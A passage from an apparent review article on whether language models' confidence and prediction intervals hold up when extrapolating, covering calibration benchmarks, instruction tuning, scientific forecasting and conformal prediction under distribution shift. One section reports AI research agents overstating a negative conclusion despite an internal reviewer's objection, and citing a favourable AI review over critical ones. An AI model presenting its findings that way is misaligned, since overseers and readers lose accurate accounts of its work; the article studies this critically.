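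Outcome selection could therefore explain part of the decline, and it would reduce coverage somewhat more for ranges that are already too narrow. It probably doesn't explain all of a fall from over 80% to below 65%, because the wording of most questions gives a good idea of the scale. It also can't explain why overall coverage was too low, since that figure includes every question. The prompt already asked each model for its median, and grouping the questions by that median would remove the problem.

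Comparing by number of searches is fairer, because the outcome could not affect how many searches a model chose to make. Coverage fell from about 86% when models searched once to 65% when they searched five times. The researchers think models searched more on harder questions, which suggests the ranges did not widen enough to match the difficulty. But the researchers pooled all the models, so part of the decline could come from less accurate models searching more often.

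#### Dividing by the same number

To compare questions of different sizes, Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width of each range and its error by the true answer. They say this ensures that the pattern reflects real changes in the models' uncertainty. However, dividing two quantities by the same number can create a correlation between them. Consider a model that answers every question with the range 50 to 150, so that the width is always 100 and the midpoint is always 100:

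| True answer | Width divided by answer | Error divided by answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This model never adjusts its range, but the range's relative width still rises almost in step with the relative error. The real models' ranges surely varied more, and some of the reported pattern may be genuine. Bahaj and colleagues measured each range's length relative to its ends instead of the true answer, and also found wider ranges on harder sets of questions. A better test for the benchmark would compare the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end with the ratio of the median to the true answer.

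#### Large numbers and unfamiliar ones

A large number can be common in a model's training data. The population of the United States, which is over 300 million, will have appeared there many times. The data may contain nothing about how many people attended a particular village meeting, even if the number was only 14.

The size of an answer can also depend on its unit. One of the benchmark's example questions asks how much climate finance rich countries have agreed to provide each year, and its recorded answer is 300, meaning 300 billion dollars. If the answer were recorded in dollars, it would move from one of the groups with the best interval scores to the group with the worst, even though the fact would be no less familiar.

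Some of the questions, including that one, require little extrapolation. Countries agreed on the 300 billion dollars in November 2024, well before the benchmark's news archive begins. Another question is about the confirmed death toll of a plane crash in June 2025, inside the period that the archive covers. Qin and Andriushchenko do not break down coverage by how familiar the topic is or how far ahead the forecast is. Their benchmark is good evidence that language models' ranges are too narrow in general, but it doesn't establish whether the ranges become more or less reliable away from the training data.

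### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

Michael and colleagues introduced LifeEval and set the difficulty of its questions in advance, so they did not have to group questions by their outcomes. A typical question says that an American man is at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies. The model must also give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of his true age at death. Official US life tables give the correct probability for any guess.

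With a margin of 1 year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the true probability, but only about half as much. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Some of the effect is a statistical consequence of noisy confidence. If a model's confidence responds imperfectly to difficulty, for whatever reason, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The model would then look overconfident on a test with mostly hard questions and underconfident on one with mostly easy questions.

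The models differed greatly. The fourth column below gives the rate at which overconfidence rose with difficulty. A rate of 0 means that confidence fell enough to match the rise in difficulty, and a rate of 1 means that confidence didn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | Answers showing clear recall of the life tables |
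|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 | 72% |

GPT-4o's confidence was only 5 points too high on average, but it changed little with the margin. The correlation between confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other six models.

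DeepSeek-R1's good result partly reflects recall of data it had already seen, since it often used specific values from the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never showed clear signs of recall and still adjusted its confidence well. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded every answer with signs of recall.

LifeEval is hard mostly because of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself. Nobody can predict one person's death to within a year, even though American lifespans are a very familiar subject. The test therefore measures whether a model's ranges reflect how noisy an outcome is. A model could pass it and still give ranges that are too narrow for the lifespans of an animal that hardly appears in its training data.

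Across all six sets of questions in the study, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The gap was much larger on some hard questions. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, GPT-4o gave an average confidence of 86% and answered 36% correctly.

### How instruction tuning affects stated uncertainty

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use instruction tuning to turn it into an assistant that follows requests. Several studies have found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident.

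*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between token probabilities and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 19 for the tuned ones. For the tuned models, it rose to 22 in the chat format that people normally use. Tuning also improved accuracy by an average of 3.7 points.

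Part of the problem is that models state higher confidence in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. A user can reduce this bias by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right.

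Tuning also affects answers that should be uncertain because the outcome is random. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and asked models to complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn from it. The correct probability of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The researchers found that tuning generally concentrated models' probabilities too much. Base models are harder to judge on this test because they gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%, with the rest on other words.

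*Evaluating language models as risk scores* used US census data to test 17 models on personal outcomes that the available information could not fully determine. Base models overstated the uncertainty and tuned models understated it, which suggests that base models are not simply better. Asking the tuned models to state a probability in words gave much better calibration than using their answer probabilities.

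These experiments measured probabilities for given options, not the width of numerical ranges. They make it plausible that tuning also narrows stated ranges, but a direct test would compare the ranges that the base and tuned versions of the same model give for the same questions. There seems to be no published test of this kind, or of whether tuning does more harm on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

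### Obscure facts

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, comes closer to varying familiarity itself. The study asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were before and after answering trivia questions in English. It then used the same questions translated into Marathi, a language of western India, and a new set of 201 questions about local events from Marathi news. All the events dated from before the models' training data ended. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

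| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 20 | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 21 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Local Marathi facts | 42 | 29 | 38 | 26 |

Changing the facts had a large effect, while changing the language had little. The models' confidence before answering the local questions barely predicted which ones they would get right. Correctly answered questions had received higher confidence than wrongly answered ones in 52% of pairs for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where guessing would give 50%.

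This suggests that confidence becomes less reliable on obscure facts. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, though overconfidence is more likely. Kale cautions that locality alone may not explain the gap, because the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways. Native speakers wrote the local questions from recent news and graded the answers by hand, while the trivia questions came from an established collection that the models may have seen in training.

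Checking an answer shrank the gap here by about 12 points for both models. But on logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 34 to 47 points after it had answered. Kale also examined a sample of wrong answers from across the study. Those with invented facts still had an average confidence of 76% after the model had seen its own answer.

### Events after the training data

A model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, seems to be a natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar events, and accuracy changes there. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions from before and after their cutoffs, telling them to ignore any knowledge of the earlier outcomes. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.11 before the cutoff and 0.24 after it. GPT-5.1's score jumped in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's in January 2025, each at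 that model's own cutoff. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.23 and 0.24.

The jump doesn't show whether the models became suitably cautious, because a calibrated forecaster and an overconfident one can get the same Brier score. A forecaster who gives 60% to one side of every question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One who gives 80% every time and is right two-thirds of the time is overconfident and also scores 0.24.

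Some models refuse to answer questions about events after their training data ends, which is one way to signal uncertainty. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found refusal rates after the apparent end of the training data ranging from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences seem to come from how developers tuned the models. A refusal can also depend on the cutoff date that a model has learned to report, rather than on the limits of its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied any knowledge of events from November 2023 onwards. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave information about a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents.

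A training cutoff also separates familiar events from unfamiliar ones only if the model learned about the earlier events. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the cutoff made no practical difference to DeepSeek R1's scores on obscure yes-or-no questions about research. Without web search, the model scored 0.47 on questions about research published before its cutoff and 0.48 on questions about later research.

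A cleaner test would compare the ranges a model states for a regularly published figure, such as monthly inflation, in months before and after the model's training cutoff. The ranges should be very narrow for months in the training data and widen sharply afterwards. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

### Longer forecasts

Ranges should also widen as the forecast date gets further away. For a price that moves at random, a range for four years ahead should be about twice as wide as one for a year ahead. There seems to be no published test of whether language models' stated ranges widen this way when only the date in the question changes.

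The closest evidence comes from token probabilities rather than stated ranges. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gave small Llama models strings of numbers from simulated physical processes and had them continue the series, adding each prediction to the input for the next step. As the models predicted further ahead, their accuracy fell but their token probabilities became more concentrated, indicating greater certainty. The two larger models became more certain than the smallest one.

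The researchers attribute this to the models treating their own predictions as observations, the same feedback that made some time-series models overconfident. The prompts contained only numbers, so a model couldn't tell where the data stopped and its own predictions began. A modern assistant asked about the year 2050 can see the date, but may or may not widen its range because of it.

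## Predicting new experiments and using AI in research

No training text can contain the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. A laboratory could use a language model's predictions to choose which experiments to run, or to skip those with predictable results. Even a model that is usually wrong would help if its confidence showed which predictions to trust.

### Ratings that did not track accuracy

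*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 405 questions from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its result. One asks how far the output of an optical device drifts in 16 minutes, and another whether the more socially tolerant of two capuchin monkey species is also better at solving puzzles. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 28% ask for a number, and the rest ask for a short written answer. The models could not search the web.

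The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Along with each answer, models and experts gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Confidence:** how likely the answer is to be correct.
- **Difficulty:** how hard the question is, given the information provided.
- **Feasibility:** whether reasoning alone could predict the outcome, without running the experiment.

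The feasibility rating comes closest to a warning about extrapolation, because a low rating means that existing knowledge is not enough to predict the outcome. The experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they reported.

Sehwag and colleagues grouped the questions by the experts' feasibility ratings and found that the models' accuracy rose with those ratings. Some outcomes were therefore easier for the models to predict than others, but the models' own ratings did not show which.

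Extra information did not improve the confidence ratings much either. When models received relevant facts chosen by experts, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, while their confidence stayed roughly the same. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most became less accurate. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 19.8% to 15.0%, while its average confidence rose from 4.38 to 4.46. This is somewhat similar to what happens when forecasting models treat their own predictions as observations, though the rise in confidence here is small.

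### Numerical questions

The pooled result hides large differences between models, which are clearest on questions that ask for a number. These figures are for answers without any background facts:

| | Accuracy, multiple choice | Accuracy, numbers | Confidence, multiple choice | Confidence, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 27% | 9% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 14% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
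| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 13% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 13% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 12% | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The experts and the models all did much worse on numerical predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence even more than the experts did, so its confidence ratings were somewhat informative. The two Gemini models barely lowered theirs. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of how feasible it was to predict the outcomes without an experiment fell from 3.9 to 2.5, but it still rated its confidence in its own numerical predictions at 4.2.

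A confidence rating that varies only with a question's format is of limited use, because it cannot help a scientist choose between two numerical predictions.

These questions are also scored strictly. A prediction counts as correct if it falls inside a range that experts set from the published result, using a margin such as 10% when the paper reported no measurement error. For the optical device, the accepted answers run from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. A model that could only narrow the drift to between 5 and 12 decibels would usually miss that range, so it should report low confidence. The models gave single numbers, so we can't tell from this test whether their ranges would have been too narrow, as language models' stated ranges usually are.

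### How good were the experts?

The expert baseline is weaker than the 80% figure suggests. The experts got 27% of the multiple-choice questions right, and random guessing would get about 25% to 33%, because the questions had three or four options. On the numerical questions, 9% is 10 correct answers out of 112.

The published percentages for the experts' backgrounds are consistent with a group of 39 people, and their overall score is consistent with one answer per question. They gave 82 correct answers. So at most about 100 of the 405 questions can have the highest feasibility rating, because 80% of a larger number would be more than 82. The gap between 5% and 80% accuracy is too large to be mostly luck, but the exact figures are uncertain.

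Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions in their fields, but sometimes only loosely. For example, the specialities listed for people who answered particle physics questions include zoology.

The experts may also have had better access to earlier work. One physicist, asked to predict a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei, answered 0.4 and rated the question very feasible. The physicist cited figures from earlier papers, including a value of about 0.4 from a previous run of the same detector. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Looking for a precedent is a sensible way to check whether a prediction is an extrapolation, but the models could not search the web for one.

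This example also shows that a new paper can report a result very close to an old one. SciPredict is good evidence that many models' ratings were poor guides to their accuracy on new experiments. But it doesn't measure how far each experiment is from earlier work, so it doesn't show whether the ratings get worse with distance from the training data.

### Training a model to give better probabilities

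A later study, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models by having them give probabilities, which are easier to grade than ratings from 1 to 5. Its 96,000 training examples and its test cases came from three areas of biology: how drugs affect gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and how genetic variants are linked to human traits.

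A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, such as tests of the same drug in different cells. It then estimates the probability that a further experiment, whose result is hidden, supports the hypothesis. The hidden results come from public databases, so the researchers could score every forecast immediately.

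Half of the hypotheses are true in this sense, so a forecaster that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the stated probability and how often hypotheses with that probability were true. The last column is the share of pairs in which a true hypothesis got a higher probability than a false one:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Gap, in percentage points | Pairs ranked correctly |
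|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 50% |
| Qwen3, before training | 0.334 | 31 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 | 75% |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.193 | 3 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 7 | 82% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could distinguish likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were so inaccurate that assigning 50% to every hypothesis would have scored better. Most of their probabilities were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence, meaning too little confidence in the hypothesis. Low probabilities can also be overconfident in the more usual sense, because a model that assigns 10% to hypotheses that are true 40% of the time assigns too much probability to their being false.

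#### A realistic starting point can look like an error

Low probabilities may be reasonable outside the benchmark. The researchers chose its hypotheses so that half would be true, but in the source data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in only about 10% of the gene and cell pairs.

Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A scientist who starts from a 10% chance should then move to 31%, while one who starts from 50% should move to 80%. Both have read the evidence correctly, but only the second will look well calibrated on this test.

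The results for the separate topics fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had Brier scores of 0.338 on drug effects and 0.292 on the genes that cancer cells need. It scored 0.202 on genetic associations, where the source catalogue consists of published positive findings. But the starting point is probably only part of the explanation. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, their calibration improved only modestly and their rankings got worse.

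#### What training changed

Ibis0 is the same open model, Qwen3, after further training. The researchers rewarded it using a proper scoring rule, 1 minus the Brier score of each forecast. The classifier version outputs a single number instead of text and was trained on the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Both versions improved greatly, and the text version reduced the average gap from 31 points to 3.

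Training also made Qwen3 overreact less to each new result. Before training, when it raised or lowered the odds of a hypothesis by a factor of 10, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.3. After training, they justified a factor of about 8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less than untrained Qwen3 but more than the trained version. Part of the measured overreaction is an artefact, because random variation in a model's answers looks like a change of belief.

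Some test results, including 53% of those on genetic associations, had appeared as evidence in the training examples. When Igoe and colleagues removed these cases, the trained models' average Brier scores changed little, by at most 0.005.

#### Did the gain carry over to new topics?

To find out, the researchers trained the classifier version on two topics and tested it on the third. These are its Brier scores on the withheld topic:

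| Withheld topic | Before training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other topics helped in every case, but only one of the three scores in the middle column is better than the score from always answering 50%. Part of the improvement in calibration carried over to a withheld topic, but practically none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones did. The typical gap (the root mean square) between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 29 to 36 points before training. After training, it was 15 to 23 points on a topic withheld from training and 6 to 10 points on a topic included in it.

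Even the better calibration may not show that the model recognises unfamiliar topics. Half of the hypotheses in every topic were true, so the model could have learned simply to keep its probabilities centred on 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the transfer. If only 10% of the hypotheses in a new field were true, always predicting 50% would still score 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 from always predicting 10%. A test on a new topic with a different share of true hypotheses would show whether the model had learned anything more general.

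### Agents that run whole studies

Predicting one result is a small part of research. An agent (a language model that can run programs and use tools over many steps) that does research also has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

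One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about extrapolation, specifically how to detect that the data given to a model such as TabPFN have shifted away from what it can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

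The agent working on TabPFN tried six statistics based on the model's internal activity as signals. None worked well, and the agent concluded that there were no useful signals of this kind. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and a proof by example. The failure of six statistics is weak evidence that others would fail too.

#### Overstating a result and failing to notice extrapolation

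An AI agent can overstate a claim in a paper for two reasons. It may assign too much confidence to the claim because it fails to detect how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. It may also overstate the claim despite having a suitable warning available. Better uncertainty estimates would help with the first problem but do little to fix the second.

The TabPFN paper looks more like the second. Before submitting it, the agent had a separate copy of the model review the draft. The copy objected that six hand-designed statistics could not show that there was no advantage in general, which is almost exactly Nguyen's criticism. The agent did not redesign the study in response.

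In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats while keeping the same data and methods. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found it so "heavily hedged" that it was often unclear what the agent had done. Giving many caveats equal weight doesn't warn readers well because they can't tell which one matters.

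The critical reviews may not have been a reliable warning either. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues note that they cannot rule this out without reviews of some good papers for comparison.

There was also evidence that the agents worked carefully. The researchers read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented data. The agents dropped their more attractive early claims when those claims failed tests. One agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. When another result seemed to reverse the negative finding about TabPFN, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

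To test directly whether agents notice when they are extrapolating, researchers could ask them before each follow-up experiment how likely a particular result is, such as a finding also holding on a new dataset. Researchers could then compare that probability with the outcome, and separately with the wording of the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not collect such forecasts. Their study was also small, covering only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

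### How a missing warning spreads

Suppose that a laboratory relies on predictions instead of running 100 planned experiments whose outcomes have the highest feasibility rating. About 20 of the predictions will be wrong if the ratings and predictions come from experts like those in SciPredict, and about 80 will be wrong if they come from the models. In either case, the laboratory will not discover the errors, because it never ran the experiments.

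Choosing candidates by their predicted value causes a subtler problem. Imagine 1,000 candidate materials whose true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For 900 of them, which resemble the training data, the model's predictions miss by a standard deviation of 0.5. For the other 100, which are unfamiliar, they miss by a standard deviation of 2. The model gives no sign of the difference, and the laboratory tests the ten candidates with the highest predictions. On average, it would choose the following:

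| Type of candidate | Number in the top ten | Average prediction | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Unfamiliar candidates make up a tenth of the pool but eight of the ten selected. Their predictions vary more, so more of them are extremely high by chance, even though the candidates are no better than the others. A search for the best candidate therefore favours the cases where the model is least reliable.

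A correct warning would largely solve this problem. Given these error sizes, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is 80% of the predicted value for a familiar candidate and 20% for an unfamiliar one. Ranking by these adjusted estimates would fill nearly all ten places with familiar candidates, and the average true quality of the ten would be about 2.4 instead of 1.2.

The laboratory would at least notice that its eight unfamiliar choices were disappointing, but it would not notice good materials that the model had underrated. Suppose that two unfamiliar materials both have a true quality of 2.5, and the model predicts 4 for one and 0.5 for the other. The laboratory tests the first and discovers that the prediction was too high. It never tests the second, so it doesn't discover that the prediction was too low. If the laboratory then retrains the model on its results, the new data will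 again leave out the underrated materials.

The first error can also stay hidden if the check is another prediction. For example, a materials search may rank crystals with an interatomic potential and send only a few for a slower, more accurate calculation.

The agents' AI research shows part of this chain in practice. The agent studying personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The agent studying TabPFN rejected its initial ideas one after another based on small or artificial datasets, and settled on a negative conclusion 40 hours earlier than planned. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Nobody knows whether the abandoned ideas would have worked, since the agents never tested them properly.

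#### Choosing experiments for what they reveal

A laboratory can also choose the experiment it would learn the most from, instead of the one with the best predicted result. Igoe and colleagues tried this with their trained model. For each possible experiment, they simulated one result that supported the hypothesis behind that experiment and one that did not. They calculated how much each result would reduce the model's uncertainty about the main hypothesis, and weighted each reduction by the probability of that result.

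The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, where a yes-or-no question has at most 1 bit. Asking a language model to choose the experiment removed at most 0.062 bits, and choosing at random removed 0.023. This comparison is biased towards the new method because the researchers measured uncertainty with the same trained model that the method used to choose experiments. The method moved belief towards the true answer only slightly faster than asking Claude Opus 5 did.

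When asked directly to choose an experiment, Ibis0 did no better than the other models. Its better probabilities helped only when the selection procedure used them in a calculation. Similarly, a laboratory would gain nothing from adding an uncertainty estimate to its software if it still ranked candidates by predicted value.

### Reliance on confident answers

The damage these errors do depends on whether people act on them. Sehwag and colleagues used another language model to classify the mistakes in wrong answers, and it found falsely confident wording in about 44% of them, but nobody in the study had to make a decision based on the answers.

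The original authors in the agent study were not misled, but they had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Ordinary reviewers have less time and often less expertise. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments in which a major conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A confident but weak paper could plausibly get through such a review.

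The agents gave too much weight to a favourable review. One of their external AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though their other reviews were far more critical. This is direct evidence of misplaced reliance by software rather than by people.

None of these three studies tested whether scientists choose different experiments when a model sounds more certain. The observed harms are therefore limited to wrong predictions on benchmarks and several days of computing that produced two papers their expert readers rejected. Missed discoveries, wasted laboratory work and false findings in the scientific literature are plausible consequences, but they are inferred from these error rates and examples like the one above.

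A laboratory could measure some of this hidden error by testing a few randomly chosen candidates that its model ranked low. In the screening example, even five random tests of unfamiliar materials would probably show that the model's predictions are typically off by about 2, four times as much as for familiar materials.

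## Whether corrections still work outside the data they were tuned on

Conformal prediction uses the size of a model's past errors to widen its future prediction intervals, with a coverage guarantee that holds for any model. But the guarantee requires new cases to resemble those on which the errors were measured, and in extrapolation they don't.

### How split conformal prediction sets a width

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version called split conformal prediction. It works as follows:

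1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes in another part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Multiply the target coverage by the number of errors plus one, round up, and call the result k. Find the k-th smallest error.
4. Add that error to every new prediction to get the upper end of the interval, and subtract it to get the lower end.

Suppose the nine calibration errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1, and the target is 80%. Then k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, the eighth smallest error is 1.5, and every interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.5. If the new case is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It has an 80% probability of taking one of the first eight places, which would put it within 1.5. For a 95% interval, k would be 10, but there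 are only nine errors, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Extrapolation breaks this assumption. For the straight line fitted to the bent curve between x = 0 and x = 10, with plenty of calibration cases from the same range, the 95% conformal interval is about ±2.2 at every x. At x = 20 it contains the outcome about 11% of the time, compared with 32% for the textbook interval, which widens with distance.

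Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over many repeated experiments, according to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). With nine calibration errors and an 80% target, the coverage a user gets has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across calibration sets.

The coverage of a conformal interval is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar and the model's errors on them are five times as large as on the rest. An interval with 90% coverage overall would then contain 93% of the familiar outcomes and 29% of the unfamiliar ones.

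The same thing happens as forecasts reach further ahead in time. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, apply split conformal prediction to pretrained forecasting models and use the same interval width for every step of the forecast. For a series that moves up or down at random, a fixed-width interval chosen to contain 90% of outcomes over 64 steps would contain more than 99% at step 10 and only about 76% at step 64.

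### One correction for every question

In the rough-estimation test by Epstein and colleagues, conformal prediction raised the average share of correct answers that fell inside the models' 99% ranges from 65% to 99%. The researchers first measured how far each correct answer fell outside the model's range on 500 calibration questions, counting answers inside the range as negative. For the 99% target, they then moved both ends of every range outwards by the fifth-largest of these 500 figures and tested the result on another 500 questions.

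The corrected ranges were wider and also scored better. GPT-4o-mini's interval score (lower is better) at the 99% level fell from 238 to 109, and the scores of the other two models also fell by more than half.

However, both sets of 500 questions came from the same collection of science competition questions, so the test satisfies the assumption almost perfectly. It confirms that the arithmetic works but doesn't measure how the ranges would do on a different kind of question. In the earlier study of GPT-4o-mini, coverage was far lower on financial reports than on general exams, so there is no reason to expect a correction tuned on the exams to be large enough for the reports.

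The correction also widens every range by the same factor, whether or not the question is familiar. Answers in this test are powers of ten, and the correction raises the upper bound's exponent and reduces the lower bound's exponent by a fixed amount. Suppose the correction is 5, and a model gives a range of 100 to 10,000 newtons for the force on a served tennis ball. The corrected range runs from a thousandth of a newton to a billion newtons. A correction determined by the few worst misses in the calibration set therefore makes the easy ranges useless, and may still leave the ranges for unfamiliar quantities too narrow.

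One could instead multiply the width of each range by a constant, which would add more width to ranges that were already wide. This helps only if the model's ranges are wider for unfamiliar questions, which is in doubt.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The extended method weights each calibration error by how common its input is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the old one. It weights the new case the same way and treats its error as infinite because that error is unknown. The interval's half-width is the smallest error at which the cumulative share of the weight reaches the target coverage.

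Say that in the earlier example the six smallest errors came from small inputs and the three largest from large inputs. In the new setting, large inputs make up two-thirds of cases instead of one-third. The small-input errors then have a weight of 0.5 each and the large-input errors a weight of 2. For a new large input:

| Errors up to | Accumulated weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 27% |
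| 1.2 | 5 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 64% |
| 2.1 | 9 | 82% |
| Infinity (the new case) | 11 | 100% |

The 80% interval widens from ±1.5 to ±2.1. A new small input would also get ±2.1, because the weights adjust the interval for the new setting as a whole, not for how unusual each input is.

To test this, Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They built a shifted test set by drawing more often from cases with certain frequencies and airflow conditions. Averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits than it did without the shift, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the weighted intervals. By a common rule of thumb, the nine weighted errors in the example carry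 only as much information as six unweighted ones.

Every case in the shifted set came from the original data, so the test included nothing outside the range of the calibration data. The method can't go much beyond that range. In the example, the weights of the calibration errors add up to 9. Once the new case's own weight exceeds 2.25, it makes up more than 20% of the total, and the 80% interval becomes infinite. If inputs like the new one never occurred in the old setting, the ratio's denominator is zero. The theorem rules this out by requiring that every kind of input in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one. Without that condition, the calibration errors give no information about the outcome, so no finite interval can be guaranteed to contain it.

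An infinite interval at least shows the user that the method can't narrow down the answer. But analysts usually have to estimate the ratio, and an estimate can be finite where the true ratio isn't. The user then sees an ordinary-looking interval that has no guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method needs the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well, and needs the covariate shift assumption to hold. Neither condition is met when the self-driving car from San Francisco drives in Boston, because the ratio can't be estimated well for snow the car has never seen, and snow breaks the covariate shift assumption by changing how the brakes work.

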